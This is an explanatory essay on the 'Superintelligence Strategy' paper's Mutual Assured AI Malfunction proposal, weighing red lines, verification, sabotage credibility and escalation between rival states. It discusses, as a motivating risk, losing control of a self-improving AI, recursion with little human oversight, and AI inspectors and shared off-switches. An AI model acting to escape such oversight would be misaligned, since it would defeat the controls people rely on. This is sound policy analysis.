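# Mutual Assured AI Malfunction: the Superintelligence Strategy's deterrence proposal as an alternative to an AI treaty

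## What does Superintelligence Strategy propose?

*Superintelligence Strategy* is a policy paper on how states should handle the approach of superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang published it in March 2025. Hendrycks then directed the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and Wang ran Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers, while Schmidt was a former chief executive of Google. Their best-known claim is that rival powers can deter each other from racing to superintelligence by threatening to sabotage each other's AI projects, and that this deterrence can begin without a treaty. They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a situation in which any state that bids for AI dominance must expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt.

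*Superintelligence Strategy* addresses three dangers. A rival state might use superintelligence to dominate everyone else. Terrorists might use capable AI to make a biological weapon or to attack power grids and other infrastructure. And whoever builds a superintelligence might lose control of it. The proposed response has three parts, which the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* lists as deterrence, nonproliferation and competitiveness. Deterrence has to deal with both the rival state and the loss of control. Nonproliferation deals with terrorists, and competitiveness is about staying strong while the other two are in place.

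### Deterrence before AI

Deterrence means making an action less attractive by attaching penalties to it. This working definition comes from *Refining MAIM*, which David Abecassis wrote in April 2025 for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. One side sets a red line, the act that will trigger its response, and makes a threat the other side finds credible.

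Deterrence by punishment threatens harm that would follow even if the act succeeded, while deterrence by denial makes the act so likely to fail that it is hardly worth trying. In *Traditional Deterrence, Contemporary Insecurity*, Swan compares denial to securing a car. A camera or an anti-theft device sends the thief elsewhere by making the theft less promising, without punishing the thief afterwards.

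Mutual assured destruction (MAD) deters nuclear attack through the threat of punishment. Neither side attacks first because the other could still strike back with devastating force. *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, an April 2025 article by Wildeford and Delaney, describes the conditions that make this work. A nuclear launch is unmistakable, and the victim can see it coming and knows who launched it. Enough of the victim's weapons would survive to retaliate, and the retaliation would almost certainly get through. Both sides know all of this in advance.

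MAIM borrows its name from mutual assured destruction but works differently. In a later defence of the paper, *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) describe MAIM as preemption rather than retaliation, and liken it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. Rivals disable a superintelligence project before it is finished. This is mostly deterrence by denial, since the would-be builder stands to lose the project itself. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that MAIM can therefore work even if the victim never learns who was responsible, because the prospect of losing a project to sabotage is discouraging whoever the saboteur is.

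### The MAIM argument

Suppose one state is about to build a superintelligence. Either it will control the result or it will not.

If the leading state keeps control of its AI, it may gain what the paper calls a strategic monopoly, complete dominance over all other states, including those with nuclear weapons. Hendrycks gave examples in the interview *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, 2025). AI might make the oceans transparent enough to locate nuclear submarines, or design a missile defence good enough to blunt a retaliatory strike. Either would remove the fear of retaliation that MAD depends on. Hendrycks and Khoja put less weight on any one weapon than on the leading state's general ability to develop and field new inventions faster than anyone could counter them. Promises of peaceful use would not reassure a rival, because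 nothing could enforce them after such a shift.

If the builder loses control, every state is in danger, including the builder's allies. A rival therefore has a reason to intervene even if it doesn't know which of the two outcomes is coming, because both threaten its survival.

If two states reach superintelligence together, neither dominates the other, and a lead of a few months in ordinary AI development may not matter much. Superintelligence Strategy argues that a small lead in time could become a very large lead in capability through intelligence recursion, its term for fully autonomous AI research in which many AIs design the next generation of AI. If 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class AI research worked day and night and made research go ten times as fast, a decade of progress would fit into a year. Wildeford and Delaney put China about six months behind the United States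 in 2025. At ten times the speed, those six months would equal five years of ordinary progress.

Recursion also makes loss of control more likely, since AIs would design their successors with very little human oversight. The paper therefore singles it out as an activity to deter, though critics doubt that a rival could tell when it had begun.

The argument also depends on states being able to act on their fears, and Superintelligence Strategy holds that they plainly can. Frontier AI needs enormous data centres, which give off too much heat to hide or bury easily, and billions of dollars' worth of chips from a fragile supply chain. Hendrycks and Khoja judge security at most AI companies to be remarkably lax against a well-resourced state. Intelligence agencies already have the job of watching rivals' technology and preparing to disrupt it, so they would need little persuading to act.

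A state that wants a monopoly must therefore expect its rivals to find the project and disable it before it is complete. It then has little reason to start, and the race stalls. Delaney's review of the debate, *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, restates the argument with the United States in the lead and China threatened. China must expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone gets superintelligence, China must therefore be willing to sabotage American AI, and the United States must back down rather than risk a world war. The last premise is easy to miss in *Superintelligence Strategy*, where the stalemate seems to follow as soon as sabotage is possible. It does not follow if the stronger state would rather fight. Critics attack the scheme mainly over whether the threat would deter a state determined to race.

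*Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that mutual deterrence slows both sides down, because each side's project is held back by the other's threat. In a race, by contrast, each side tries to slow the other while speeding itself up.

### The escalation ladder and the cost of hiding

Sabotage comes in grades. The paper arranges them on an escalation ladder, an ordered list of responses from mild to severe that lets each side judge how far a conflict has gone:

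1. Espionage, to learn what a rival is building and how close it is.
2. Covert sabotage, which slows or spoils a project without an open attack.
3. Overt cyberattacks, which disrupt a project in plain view.
4. Kinetic attacks, meaning physical military strikes on data centres.
5. Wider hostilities, including threats against things that have nothing to do with AI.

Superintelligence Strategy calls any attack meant to disable an AI project, from covert sabotage to a military strike, a maiming attack. It presents a military strike as a last resort, and Hendrycks told Frazier and colleagues that he thought one would be pretty needless. The scheme relies on denial except at the fifth rung, which adds punishment. A state that could not reach the AI project itself could threaten harm elsewhere.

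Superintelligence Strategy argues that hardening AI projects against sabotage, by burying, dispersing or better securing data centres, is impractical. An underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one and bring total costs to several hundred billion dollars, money that would otherwise buy chips. It would also be hard to cool, and its chips would be hard to replace when better ones arrive. Rivals could interfere throughout construction, and the finished site would still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal staff.

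This argument is about cost and delay, and it is strongest for a state in a hurry, because spending several extra years on a bunker gives up the lead the bunker was meant to protect. The argument is weaker for a patient state, or for one whose AI needs fewer chips in one place.

### Keeping the standoff stable

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think states will have to work to maintain the standoff. They draw on the Cold War, when the superpowers learned that defences could be dangerous, because a state with a working missile shield might be tempted to strike first, and its rival, fearing this, might strike sooner. The United States and the Soviet Union therefore limited their missile defences in the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, so that each stayed vulnerable to the other's retaliation. By analogy, the paper proposes that states agree not to harden their AI projects against attack.

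A promise not to bury data centres may be worth asking for even though burying them is impractical, because a rumour of a buried data centre could be enough to alarm a rival. *Against racing to AGI* adds that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack and covert interference, missiles would be the only threat left, and the standoff would become dangerously unstable. Not everyone accepts the rule. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want the United States to make its AI infrastructure more resilient, and they too cite the Cold War as their model. Their proposal, written for the research organisation RAND, is *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*.

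The other upkeep measures mostly aim to keep a small act of sabotage from growing into a war. States should make the escalation ladder clear to one another, so that a cyberattack on a data centre is understood as a warning about that data centre, not as the start of a general attack. They should also build their largest data centres in remote places, so that an attack on a data centre or the infrastructure that serves it could happen without cutting off a city's power. Hendrycks compared this with "city avoidance", the later practice in nuclear planning of aiming weapons at military bases instead of cities.

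States also need to tell a dangerous project from a harmless one. A large data centre may be running a recursion or answering customers' questions, and a state that relies on spies alone could attack the wrong one. The paper suggests that states use the threat of sabotage to press each other to be more open. AI systems could do some of the inspecting. An AI inspector could examine a rival's work and report only whether it broke the rules, which would reveal fewer secrets than an inspection by foreign engineers. Later, states might share off-switches, so that more than one of them could shut down a project. By this stage the scheme has begun to look like arms control. Hendrycks and Khoja accept this, writing that the minimal forms of MAIM need no new treaty but that the more stable forms include enforcement and verification, in which one state checks that another keeps to agreed limits.

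### Nonproliferation and competitiveness

Deterrence works on governments that have something to lose and can weigh the loss. It does little against a terrorist group, which has no data centre to sabotage and may not care about reprisals. Superintelligence Strategy therefore proposes nonproliferation to keep dangerous AI from actors that can't be deterred.

The measures are modelled on older controls on nuclear, chemical and biological materials. Governments would track high-end AI chips and watch shipments for smuggling. Developers would guard model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI, as states guard classified intelligence. They would also build in safeguards against misuse, much as DNA synthesis companies screen orders for sequences that could be used to make a pathogen. Hendrycks expects the United States and China to cooperate on these measures even while they threaten each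 other's largest projects. He argued to Frazier and colleagues that an AI with expert knowledge of viruses would be very useful to a small group that wanted to do harm, but would add little to a superpower's strength. The two powers therefore share an interest in controlling such an AI, whereas one that could find nuclear submarines would give them a motive for sabotage.

The strategy's two parts conflict somewhat, because nonproliferation asks companies to lock up their model weights while deterrence requires that rival governments can see inside those same companies. Hendrycks's solution is to stop short of security that could keep out a superpower. He also doubts that such security is feasible. Chinese nationals make up a double-digit percentage of top researchers at the leading American companies, he said, and dismissing them or requiring security clearances for everyone would wreck the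 companies' ability to compete. He cited the Open Skies Treaty, under which states allow observation flights over each other's territory, as a case where less secrecy increased stability. The goal is therefore security that stops terrorist groups but not foreign intelligence services, and it is not obvious how long any level of security would stay in that range as AI gets better at breaking in.

Competitiveness covers what a state may do to grow stronger without seeking a monopoly. Chip making is the most urgent item. According to Hendrycks, companies in the United States and allied countries add more than 90 per cent of the value in the AI chip supply chain, but the chain ends in Taiwan, and a Chinese invasion or blockade would wipe out America's main advantage. Superintelligence Strategy therefore recommends making advanced chips in the United States. It also recommends equipping the armed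 forces with drones and other AI-enabled weapons, and creating legal duties for AI agents, which are AI systems that act on a person's behalf. Hendrycks would hold an agent to the standard that courts apply to a reasonable person, with stricter duties where it handles someone's affairs in trust.

Some of this is only loosely connected to deterrence, and the legal duties hardly at all. The chips and drones matter more to deterrence. Hendrycks and Khoja observe that a state with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might turn to preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their best models. A state with a secure supply of its own chips and weapons has less reason to panic. Hendrycks and Khoja also want states that cannot race to superintelligence to be able to compete in robotics, chip making and drones instead, as the United States and the Soviet Union kept competing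 after both had given up hope of a nuclear monopoly.

### Why not a Manhattan Project?

The main plan Superintelligence Strategy opposes had some support in Washington. In November 2024 the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a Manhattan Project-style programme to reach human-level AI first. According to Hendrycks, the hope behind the plan is that the United States will extend its lead, build superintelligence and then tell other countries what to do.

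Superintelligence Strategy opposes an American Manhattan Project for superintelligence, first because nobody could keep it secret. The original project was hidden in the desert, but satellites would spot a trillion-dollar data centre there today, and people would notice if several hundred leading researchers vanished. Rivals would then see the project as a bid for dominance. The plan assumes that they would accept either permanent inferiority or the risk of a catastrophe they had no part in choosing, but the paper argues that they would act to stop it. America could not count on a comfortable lead either, since Chinese developers had come much closer by early 2025. A crash programme would also rush recursion, the stage at which humans are most likely to lose control. The paper rejects a voluntary moratorium as well, chiefly on the grounds that nothing would enforce it.

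Superintelligence Strategy favors an eventual end to the stalemate and expects it to give way to a slow intelligence recursion supervised by several states, with a low tolerance for risk and an agreement to share the benefits. This would be the same technical process that MAIM is meant to deter. A state that rushed it alone would invite sabotage, but on this view, states that ran it together and slowly would no longer have reason to interfere with each other. Hendrycks told Frazier and colleagues only that this would come "much later on". Hendrycks and Khoja give deterrence the modest role of gaining some years until states can move to an arrangement they can verify.

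### Prediction or recommendation?

Readers have disagreed about whether MAIM is a forecast that states will sabotage a rival's bid for superintelligence, or advice that they should make the threat of sabotage work. Wildeford and Delaney complained that the paper blurs the two, and assessed only the forecast. A defender of the paper, replying below their article, conceded that the point could have been clearer.

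Superintelligence Strategy presents Mutual Assured AI Malfunction as both a forecast and a recommendation. It argues that states are already approaching a standoff like the nuclear one, because large AI projects are vulnerable and rivals have reason to exploit this. Maintaining the standoff could still take care, so the paper recommends ways to do it. A commenter defending the proposal below Wildeford and Delaney's article explained that the forecast rests on present facts, such as the concentration of computing power in a few places, and that the advice is to preserve mutual vulnerability if those facts change. For example, states might agree to keep their chips centralised even after it became possible to scatter them.

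In his interview, Hendrycks said that he was describing where the world might be later, and that he did not believe China was thinking in these terms yet. But the CAIS Action Fund, the advocacy arm of his centre, said that policymakers must put the strategy into action, and it based its submission to the US government's AI Action Plan on the strategy's three parts. Delaney returned to the subject after his article with Wildeford and concluded that the paper had defended both claims all along, which he called "descriptive MAIM" and "normative MAIM".

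Outside support for the forecast has been cautious. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), by researchers at MIRI, acknowledges that a regime of threatened sabotage may be the default, but expresses considerable uncertainty about how likely and how stable it would be.

The distinction matters in practice because a government could accept one claim and reject the other. A government that doubts its rivals would ever attack a data centre has little reason to leave its own data centres exposed for the sake of stability. Even if it is sure they would attack, it might prefer to harden its projects and promise massive retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney call this alternative risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM would be without firm understandings about red lines.

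## Could states agree on a red line and see it being crossed?

A government that threatens to sabotage a rival's dangerous AI projects has to tell the rival which projects count as dangerous, and it has to notice when one begins. David Abecassis, in his essay for MIRI, set out seven conditions for successful deterrence. The first three concern the red line:

1. The rival cannot take the unwanted action without crossing the line.
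2. The deterring state can monitor the line.
3. The deterring state can communicate the line clearly.

The other four criteria concern whether the threatened consequences are credible and severe enough, and whether consequences affect the rival's decisions at all. Abecassis thought MAIM's major problem was that no line meets the first three.

### An intelligence recursion as the line

*Superintelligence Strategy* does not set one precise red line. Its appendix lists some critical capabilities, including sophisticated cyberattack, expert-level virology and fully autonomous AI research. Hendrycks has since used the last of these, an intelligence recursion, as his example of a red line. He expects that it would take months and that rivals could notice and disrupt it.

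The definition depends on the word "fully". A company whose AIs write the code while people choose the experiments is permitted, but it could start a recursion with the same models and chips by letting the AIs choose the experiments too. Abecassis calls this a very short "breakout" distance, borrowing nuclear analysts' term for the step from a permitted programme to a bomb. A rival would have to watch very closely and respond almost at once, which he considers practically impossible.

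He also expects "salami slicing", in which a state advances by steps each too small to justify a response. Each new model speeds up AI researchers a little more than the last, and no single model marks the start of a recursion.

The line could instead be drawn earlier, at the capabilities that would make a recursion possible. But AI improves broadly, so a model that is better at programming is probably better at AI research too, and a limit on research ability would also catch ordinary products. Developers also can't predict how good their next model will be at a given task, such as finding software vulnerabilities. And a model that passes an inspection could cross the line a few months later, because its abilities can keep growing after its main training, through further training or through scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and work on long tasks. Abecassis prefers a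 much earlier line, on chip-making or concentrations of computing power.

### How close the line was in late 2026

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research are improving fast and getting harder to measure. The ability to judge which research is worth doing is especially hard to score. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, built a test of this ability from 92 pairs of AI safety proposals, and estimated that human researchers agree with the test's answers only 77 per cent of the time. If experts disagree that often about which proposal is better, rival governments will struggle to agree on when an AI can make the choice unaided.

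METR has also done the closest outside study of a whole company. Lorica (2026) recounts in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR's team spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal performance data, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and tentatively attributed 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI assistance. The estimated speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the team analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when they included other companies' models.

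Anthropic was unsure too. In August 2026 it reported publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version of that report called it plausible that the speedup was above two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models to be low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

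If a company and its invited examiners can't be sure whether a threshold has been crossed, a foreign intelligence service will find it even harder to tell. The evidence from 2026 suggests that Abecassis was right about small steps.

Vague boundaries also do more harm under MAIM than under other schemes. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, tried to specify which uses of computing power a limit on AI progress should cover. They found the boundaries too fuzzy for an exact classification and chose to err towards counting harmless work as capabilities work. That error wastes some chips when the limit applies to a company's computing budget, but under MAIM it would lead a state to sabotage a harmless data centre.

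### What a rival can see from outside

Jason Ross Arnold's article in the online publication AI Frontiers, *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), makes the fullest case that states would misread each other. In his examples, the United States might see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it was surging ahead, when China was only preparing a national cloud computing service. Or American spies might miss a powerful new model architecture and let China reach superintelligence unopposed.

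Both errors can happen because chips, computing power and data centres are the easiest things to count but are unreliable guides to progress. Better algorithms, architectures and use of data can matter as much. Arnold gives the example of DeepSeek-R1, which a Chinese company released in January 2025 after spending considerably less than American developers had on comparable models. Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised.

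DeepSeek-R1 is good evidence that intelligence services can miss an efficient new model, but weaker evidence that they would miss a recursion, because running thousands of AI researchers day and night takes a great many chips. However, a company may already own those chips for serving customers, so a rival could count them correctly and still not know what they were being used for.

Arnold adds that progress could come faster than analysts can interpret it, and that they would have to follow many laboratories at once. At least a dozen in the United States develop frontier models, some across several sites. He thinks China has the easier task for now, because security at Western companies is lax, while leading Chinese firms have close ties to a state with few limits on domestic surveillance. But Chinese firms increasingly publish their models, which Americans can study.

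A spy who can check a rival's progress can often steal its methods too, so the rival can't easily tell monitoring from theft. Each state also has reason to hide its progress or spread false reports of weakness, since looking advanced invites sabotage.

### The circularity charge

Abecassis called it circular to rely on the threat of sabotage to win inspections. A state threatens sabotage if its rival crosses a line, but without inspections it can't tell whether the rival has crossed it, and it gets the inspections only if the threat has already worked.

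The only solution he saw was for a state to threaten things it could already see, such as ordinary AI projects or assets unrelated to AI, until the rival admitted inspectors. He thought this seemed unprecedented and was close to blackmail, which the rival would have reason to resist. Inspections obtained by coercion would also need especially close scrutiny before anyone trusted them.

Hendrycks and Khoja propose a gradual route, in which deterrence starts with each state's own spies and saboteurs and develops into agreed verification. This avoids the circularity if espionage is good enough to support the first threats. China's may be, because American companies are poorly secured. Arnold's comparison gives less reason to think that American espionage is good enough, and mutual deterrence would start badly if only one side could see what the other was doing.

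### Can a vague line deter?

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that deterrence does not need a precise line announced in advance. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have never said how destructive it would have to be, and no rival seems willing to test the threshold. Laws also work with vague terms such as "reasonable". But Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a threat to act on "AGI" (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI as capable as a person across most tasks) would be too vague to guide anyone.

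This answers the demand for precision in Abecassis's third condition well, but it helps much less with the second. When a power grid fails, everyone can see it, and the only open question is how much damage is too much. With a recursion, the two sides may disagree about whether anything has happened at all, and a vague line adds to that confusion.

They also reply that continuing talks can sharpen a vague line, as each state explains how it would respond to particular developments. That seems right, and it suits a technology that changes every few months, but talks reach only the people who take part. *Against racing to AGI* warns that MAIM works only if the key decision-makers already believe in it, and that there is always someone who doesn't get the word. In AI, that person could as easily be a company executive as a general.

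If talks fail, Hendrycks and Khoja say, a state can use an early act of sabotage to signal to a rival that it has crossed a line. This is in tension with their argument that MAIM works even when the victim never learns who was responsible. An anonymous failure in a data centre may discourage the builder, but the builder can't tell from it whose line it crossed or how to get back behind that line.

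They also dispute how fast a recursion would move. They take Abecassis to be warning of one that lasts days to weeks, and reply that most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months to years, and that this would leave plenty of time to act. Arnold worries about a faster takeoff, citing the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 description of one that takes minutes, hours or days.

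Events up to late 2026 favour the slower view, at least for the approach to a recursion. METR found that the pace of progress had doubled and that AI's contribution had apparently grown since late 2025. It saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) took the findings to mean that, on a naive extrapolation, full recursive self-improvement could be less than a year away. A gradual approach gives rivals time, but it also makes salami slicing easier. Even a recursion that lasted months might give only a short warning. If it ran at ten times the normal pace and a rival took two months to notice, the builder would have gained 20 months of ordinary progress by then.

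As a fallback, Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that states could use inspections to enforce earlier lines with wider safety margins if a recursion turns out to be too close to superintelligence. That would help a great deal, but the inspections would have to be in place first.

### What outsiders can check today

Satellite photography works without the other side's consent. The United States and the Soviet Union relied on it from 1972 to check compliance with their arms limits. It can show that a large data centre is being built and roughly how big it is, but not what the chips inside are doing.

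Chip tracking is less mature. Hendrycks and colleagues describe adding a location feature to chip firmware as a well-defined technical problem, but checking that owners have retired old chips as an open-ended one. A location check would reveal an undeclared cluster of tracked chips, but not what a declared cluster was computing.

On-site inspection has been used in nuclear arms control. In AI, METR's work at Anthropic is a useful trial, though under much easier conditions than a foreign inspector would face. Anthropic invited METR and shared private data with it, but did not give it unrestricted access. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to keep out information that could speed up other AI developers. A Chinese inspector would be working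 for the kind of reader those redactions were meant to exclude. Much of the redacted evidence also had several plausible interpretations, so access alone would not have settled the matter.

AI inspectors are meant to solve this secrecy problem, but they remain a proposal. Arnold objects that the tools might not exist until after AI has passed the critical thresholds. Both states would also have to trust the inspecting AI and whoever trained it. In September 2025, Hendrycks and Khoja described the work on location checks and AI-assisted inspection as early but promising.

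A treaty would need the same instruments, so their immaturity is a problem for both approaches. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* includes how states could monitor each other's AI activities among its open research questions.

### A number for the line

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a limit that, unlike "fully autonomous research", comes with a number. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that developers should compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. The test splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and records the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. For N tokens with probabilities p₁ to p_N:

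log-perplexity = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N) / N

A lower score means better prediction. Scores for OpenAI's models have fallen from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to under 0.8. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated that the score fell by about 0.022 per year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 per year after that.

Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at scores of roughly 0.68 to 0.70, but does not know what they will be. He wants developers to commit to common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and to hold there until they can better understand and monitor AI behaviour. Stanciuc (2026) noted in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that he named neither a first limit nor a date. Eight days later, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman also called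 for agreed limits, with safeguards before each step up, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published his company's own curve and offered to work on shared measures, but cautioned that a complete scheme would have to mitigate three drawbacks of basing a limit on perplexity. One is that the score does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches a model to solve problems and write code. A limit on perplexity alone would therefore leave developers free to keep improving their models at that stage.

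The evidence supports Abecassis's point that perplexity misses growth in capability after training. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, pointed out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores despite almost three years of progress between them. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, studied 19 open-weight reasoning models and estimated that, when perplexity stayed the same, capability rose about 52 per cent as fast as it did at the open-weight frontier (95 per cent confidence interval: 35 to 75 per cent). If that holds for the leading companies' private models, which Ivanov thinks is far from certain, a cap would at most halve the speed of progress.

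The score could be easy to game. Ivanov gives the example of a model that never produces the letter Z, which has infinite perplexity however capable it is. Scores can also mislead without any gaming. David Manheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, observed that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its models' score per token and would make them look closer to any limit. Ivanov corrected for such differences in open models, so this second problem seems solvable.

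The greater difficulty for a rival government is getting the score at all. Measuring perplexity requires running a test on the model itself, which a satellite can't do, so a state that doesn't trust the developer would need its own inspector on site.

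## Would the threat of sabotage prevent a race or start a war?

Even if a state can see its rival crossing a red line, the threat of sabotage deters only a rival that believes in it and fears it enough. The last four of the seven conditions in Abecassis's essay for MIRI concern this threat:

4. The rival believes that the deterring state is able to carry out the threat.
5. The rival believes that the deterring state is willing to.
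6. The threatened cost outweighs what the rival stands to gain.
7. The rival weighs costs and benefits when it decides.

Abecassis mainly doubts that sabotage could do enough damage. He expects it to delay AI projects without stopping them, and a delay may matter little compared with world dominance.

### Does sabotage stop a project or delay it?

Tampering with a model during training would set the developer back somewhat. But developers track a model's performance closely as it trains, so Abecassis thinks they could notice the damage and return to an earlier version. For attacks that destroy hardware, he cites Stuxnet as a precedent. This computer worm damaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme, but it probably affected only 11 per cent of those it could have. AI chips are spread over different sites and operators, and he expects defenders to interrupt a similar attack before it reached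 most of them. It would also be hard to hit enough targets with missiles or drones.

Abecassis's other evidence comes from tabletop exercises, in which people act out a crisis in the roles of governments and companies. In two of these, Superintelligence Rising and AI 2027, the American and Chinese sides commonly sabotaged each other's projects in secret, and both continued more slowly. He had not yet seen a game in which espionage, cyberattacks or even military strikes stopped AI development.

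This evidence is fairly weak. Stuxnet's makers wanted it to go unnoticed, so its limited reach is better evidence about covert sabotage than about an open attack. Abecassis calls the exercises a limited sample, and according to an article in the defence publication War on the Rocks, wargames usually have few runs and uncontrolled variables. The damage sabotage does in a game also depends on the rules its designers wrote.

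Sabotage seems more likely to delay AI development than to stop it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out in *Against racing to AGI* that AI also advances through better algorithms and chips, which don't depend on large clusters in particular places. As developers learn to train models across scattered sites, attacks on big data centres will matter less. They add that even states with leading cyber forces have rarely managed to cause severe, targeted damage with cyberattacks in wartime.

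*Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage*, a 2025 critique by RAND researchers Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, makes a similar objection to military strikes. Mazarr later summarised the argument in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, writing that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. That is a good argument against trying to destroy a country's whole AI industry. But MAIM may only require disabling one project, though the saboteur would have to know which one.

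Hendrycks and Khoja need deterrence to last only some years, and they think a powerful state could block the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years. Whether such a delay would be enough to deter a state depends on how far ahead it is. A state that is six months ahead and loses a year to sabotage may no longer reach superintelligence first, which was its reason for racing. The same delay matters much less to a state that is three years ahead, or to one that is slowing its rival by just as much, as happened in the exercises.

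### Would a state carry out the threat?

Wildeford and Delaney see the biggest problem as the target of sabotage being able to threaten retaliation. The 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, a statement of American nuclear policy, said that the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with a nuclear strike. China could therefore risk nuclear war by attacking an American AI project, especially with missiles. Its leaders might prefer to accept the risks of American superintelligence.

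Existing norms also favour the builder, since training an AI is normal, unlike firing missiles at a data centre. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) find it hard to imagine either power going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over apparently harmless activity. They also expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until there is concrete evidence of it. Still, they think a state might risk nuclear war to keep a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis. This would be most likely if the rival's AIs were evidently improving themselves rapidly, the development outsiders would find hardest to confirm.

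Hendrycks and Khoja reply that norms adapt to strategic conditions, and that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. They argue that a bid for total dominance could count as an act of war, and that sabotaging it would be self-defence. The norm against attacking data centres has already weakened. Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026, during its war with the United States. But the war was already under way and neither host country has nuclear weapons, so the attacks are a poor guide to what China or the United States would do to each other in peacetime.

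Abecassis concedes that an escalation ladder could help, because a state can prove its determination in small steps. A threat of covert sabotage is more credible than a threat of a missile strike. But the attacks a state would be most willing to make are also the least likely to stop a project.

### An illustrative calculation

A simple example shows how much the threat has to achieve. The numbers are invented. Suppose a state values success in the race at 100 and abstaining at 0, and loses 20 if its rivals stop the project. If p is the probability that they stop it, racing is worth

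100 × (1 − p) − 20 × p = 100 − 120p

This falls below 0 only when p is greater than 100/120, so sabotage must succeed more than about 83 per cent of the time to deter this state, and the state must believe that it will.

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr would dispute the loss of 20. In a passage that Hendrycks and Khoja quote, they argue that a state that halts its AI programme is essentially as badly off as one whose programme is sabotaged, because either way it loses the programme. If so, a state loses no more by racing and being stopped than by abstaining, and any chance of success makes racing worthwhile.

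Now suppose that sabotage is certain but only delays the project. It cuts the prize from 100 to 60 and still does 20 of damage, so racing leaves the state with a net gain of 40. Its rivals would have to add punishment worth more than 40 to deter it. Abecassis makes the same argument without numbers. If sabotage can only delay, he expects MAIM to depend on threats to attack things unrelated to AI or to begin general hostilities, and these carry a much greater risk of uncontrolled escalation.

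The calculation changes again if the state expects a rival to build superintelligence and use it to dominate the state. Abstaining is then worth −100. With a 90 per cent chance of being stopped, racing is worth 10 − 18 = −8, which is far better than abstaining. Even certain sabotage would not deter the state, because racing would still be worth −20.

That result assumes that a state whose project is stopped escapes domination, perhaps because its rival's project fails too. If the rival dominates it anyway, being stopped has a total payoff of −120. Racing then has an expected payoff of −98, barely better than abstaining, and sabotage would deter it if it worked more than 91 per cent of the time.

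A state's confidence that it can sabotage its rival matters as much as its fear of being sabotaged. If it is sure that it can stop its rival, it can safely stay out of the race. One-sided espionage is a problem here too, because the side that knows less about its rival has less reason to trust that staying out is safe.

The −100 may be too pessimistic. Delaney argues that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome nuclear deterrence, partly because states can isolate their nuclear command systems from outside networks. Leaders who believed this would have less reason to race, but also less reason to risk a war by sabotaging someone else's project.

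Governments don't decide by expected value alone. Abecassis thinks the likely loss of a huge investment might deter cautious leaders even where racing had the higher expected value. But fear, ambition or domestic politics could make them accept risks they would normally refuse. Private companies do most AI development, and a government worried about falling behind may hesitate to restrain its own companies. Abecassis thinks the arrangement would be highly unstable because he expects neither the United States nor China to be content with possible inferiority.

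### How far does the nuclear comparison go?

Wildeford and Delaney compared MAIM with nuclear deterrence on seven points. They judged that MAIM lacked four of the features that make nuclear deterrence work (a clear red line, visibility, attribution and shared understanding) and were unsure about the other three.

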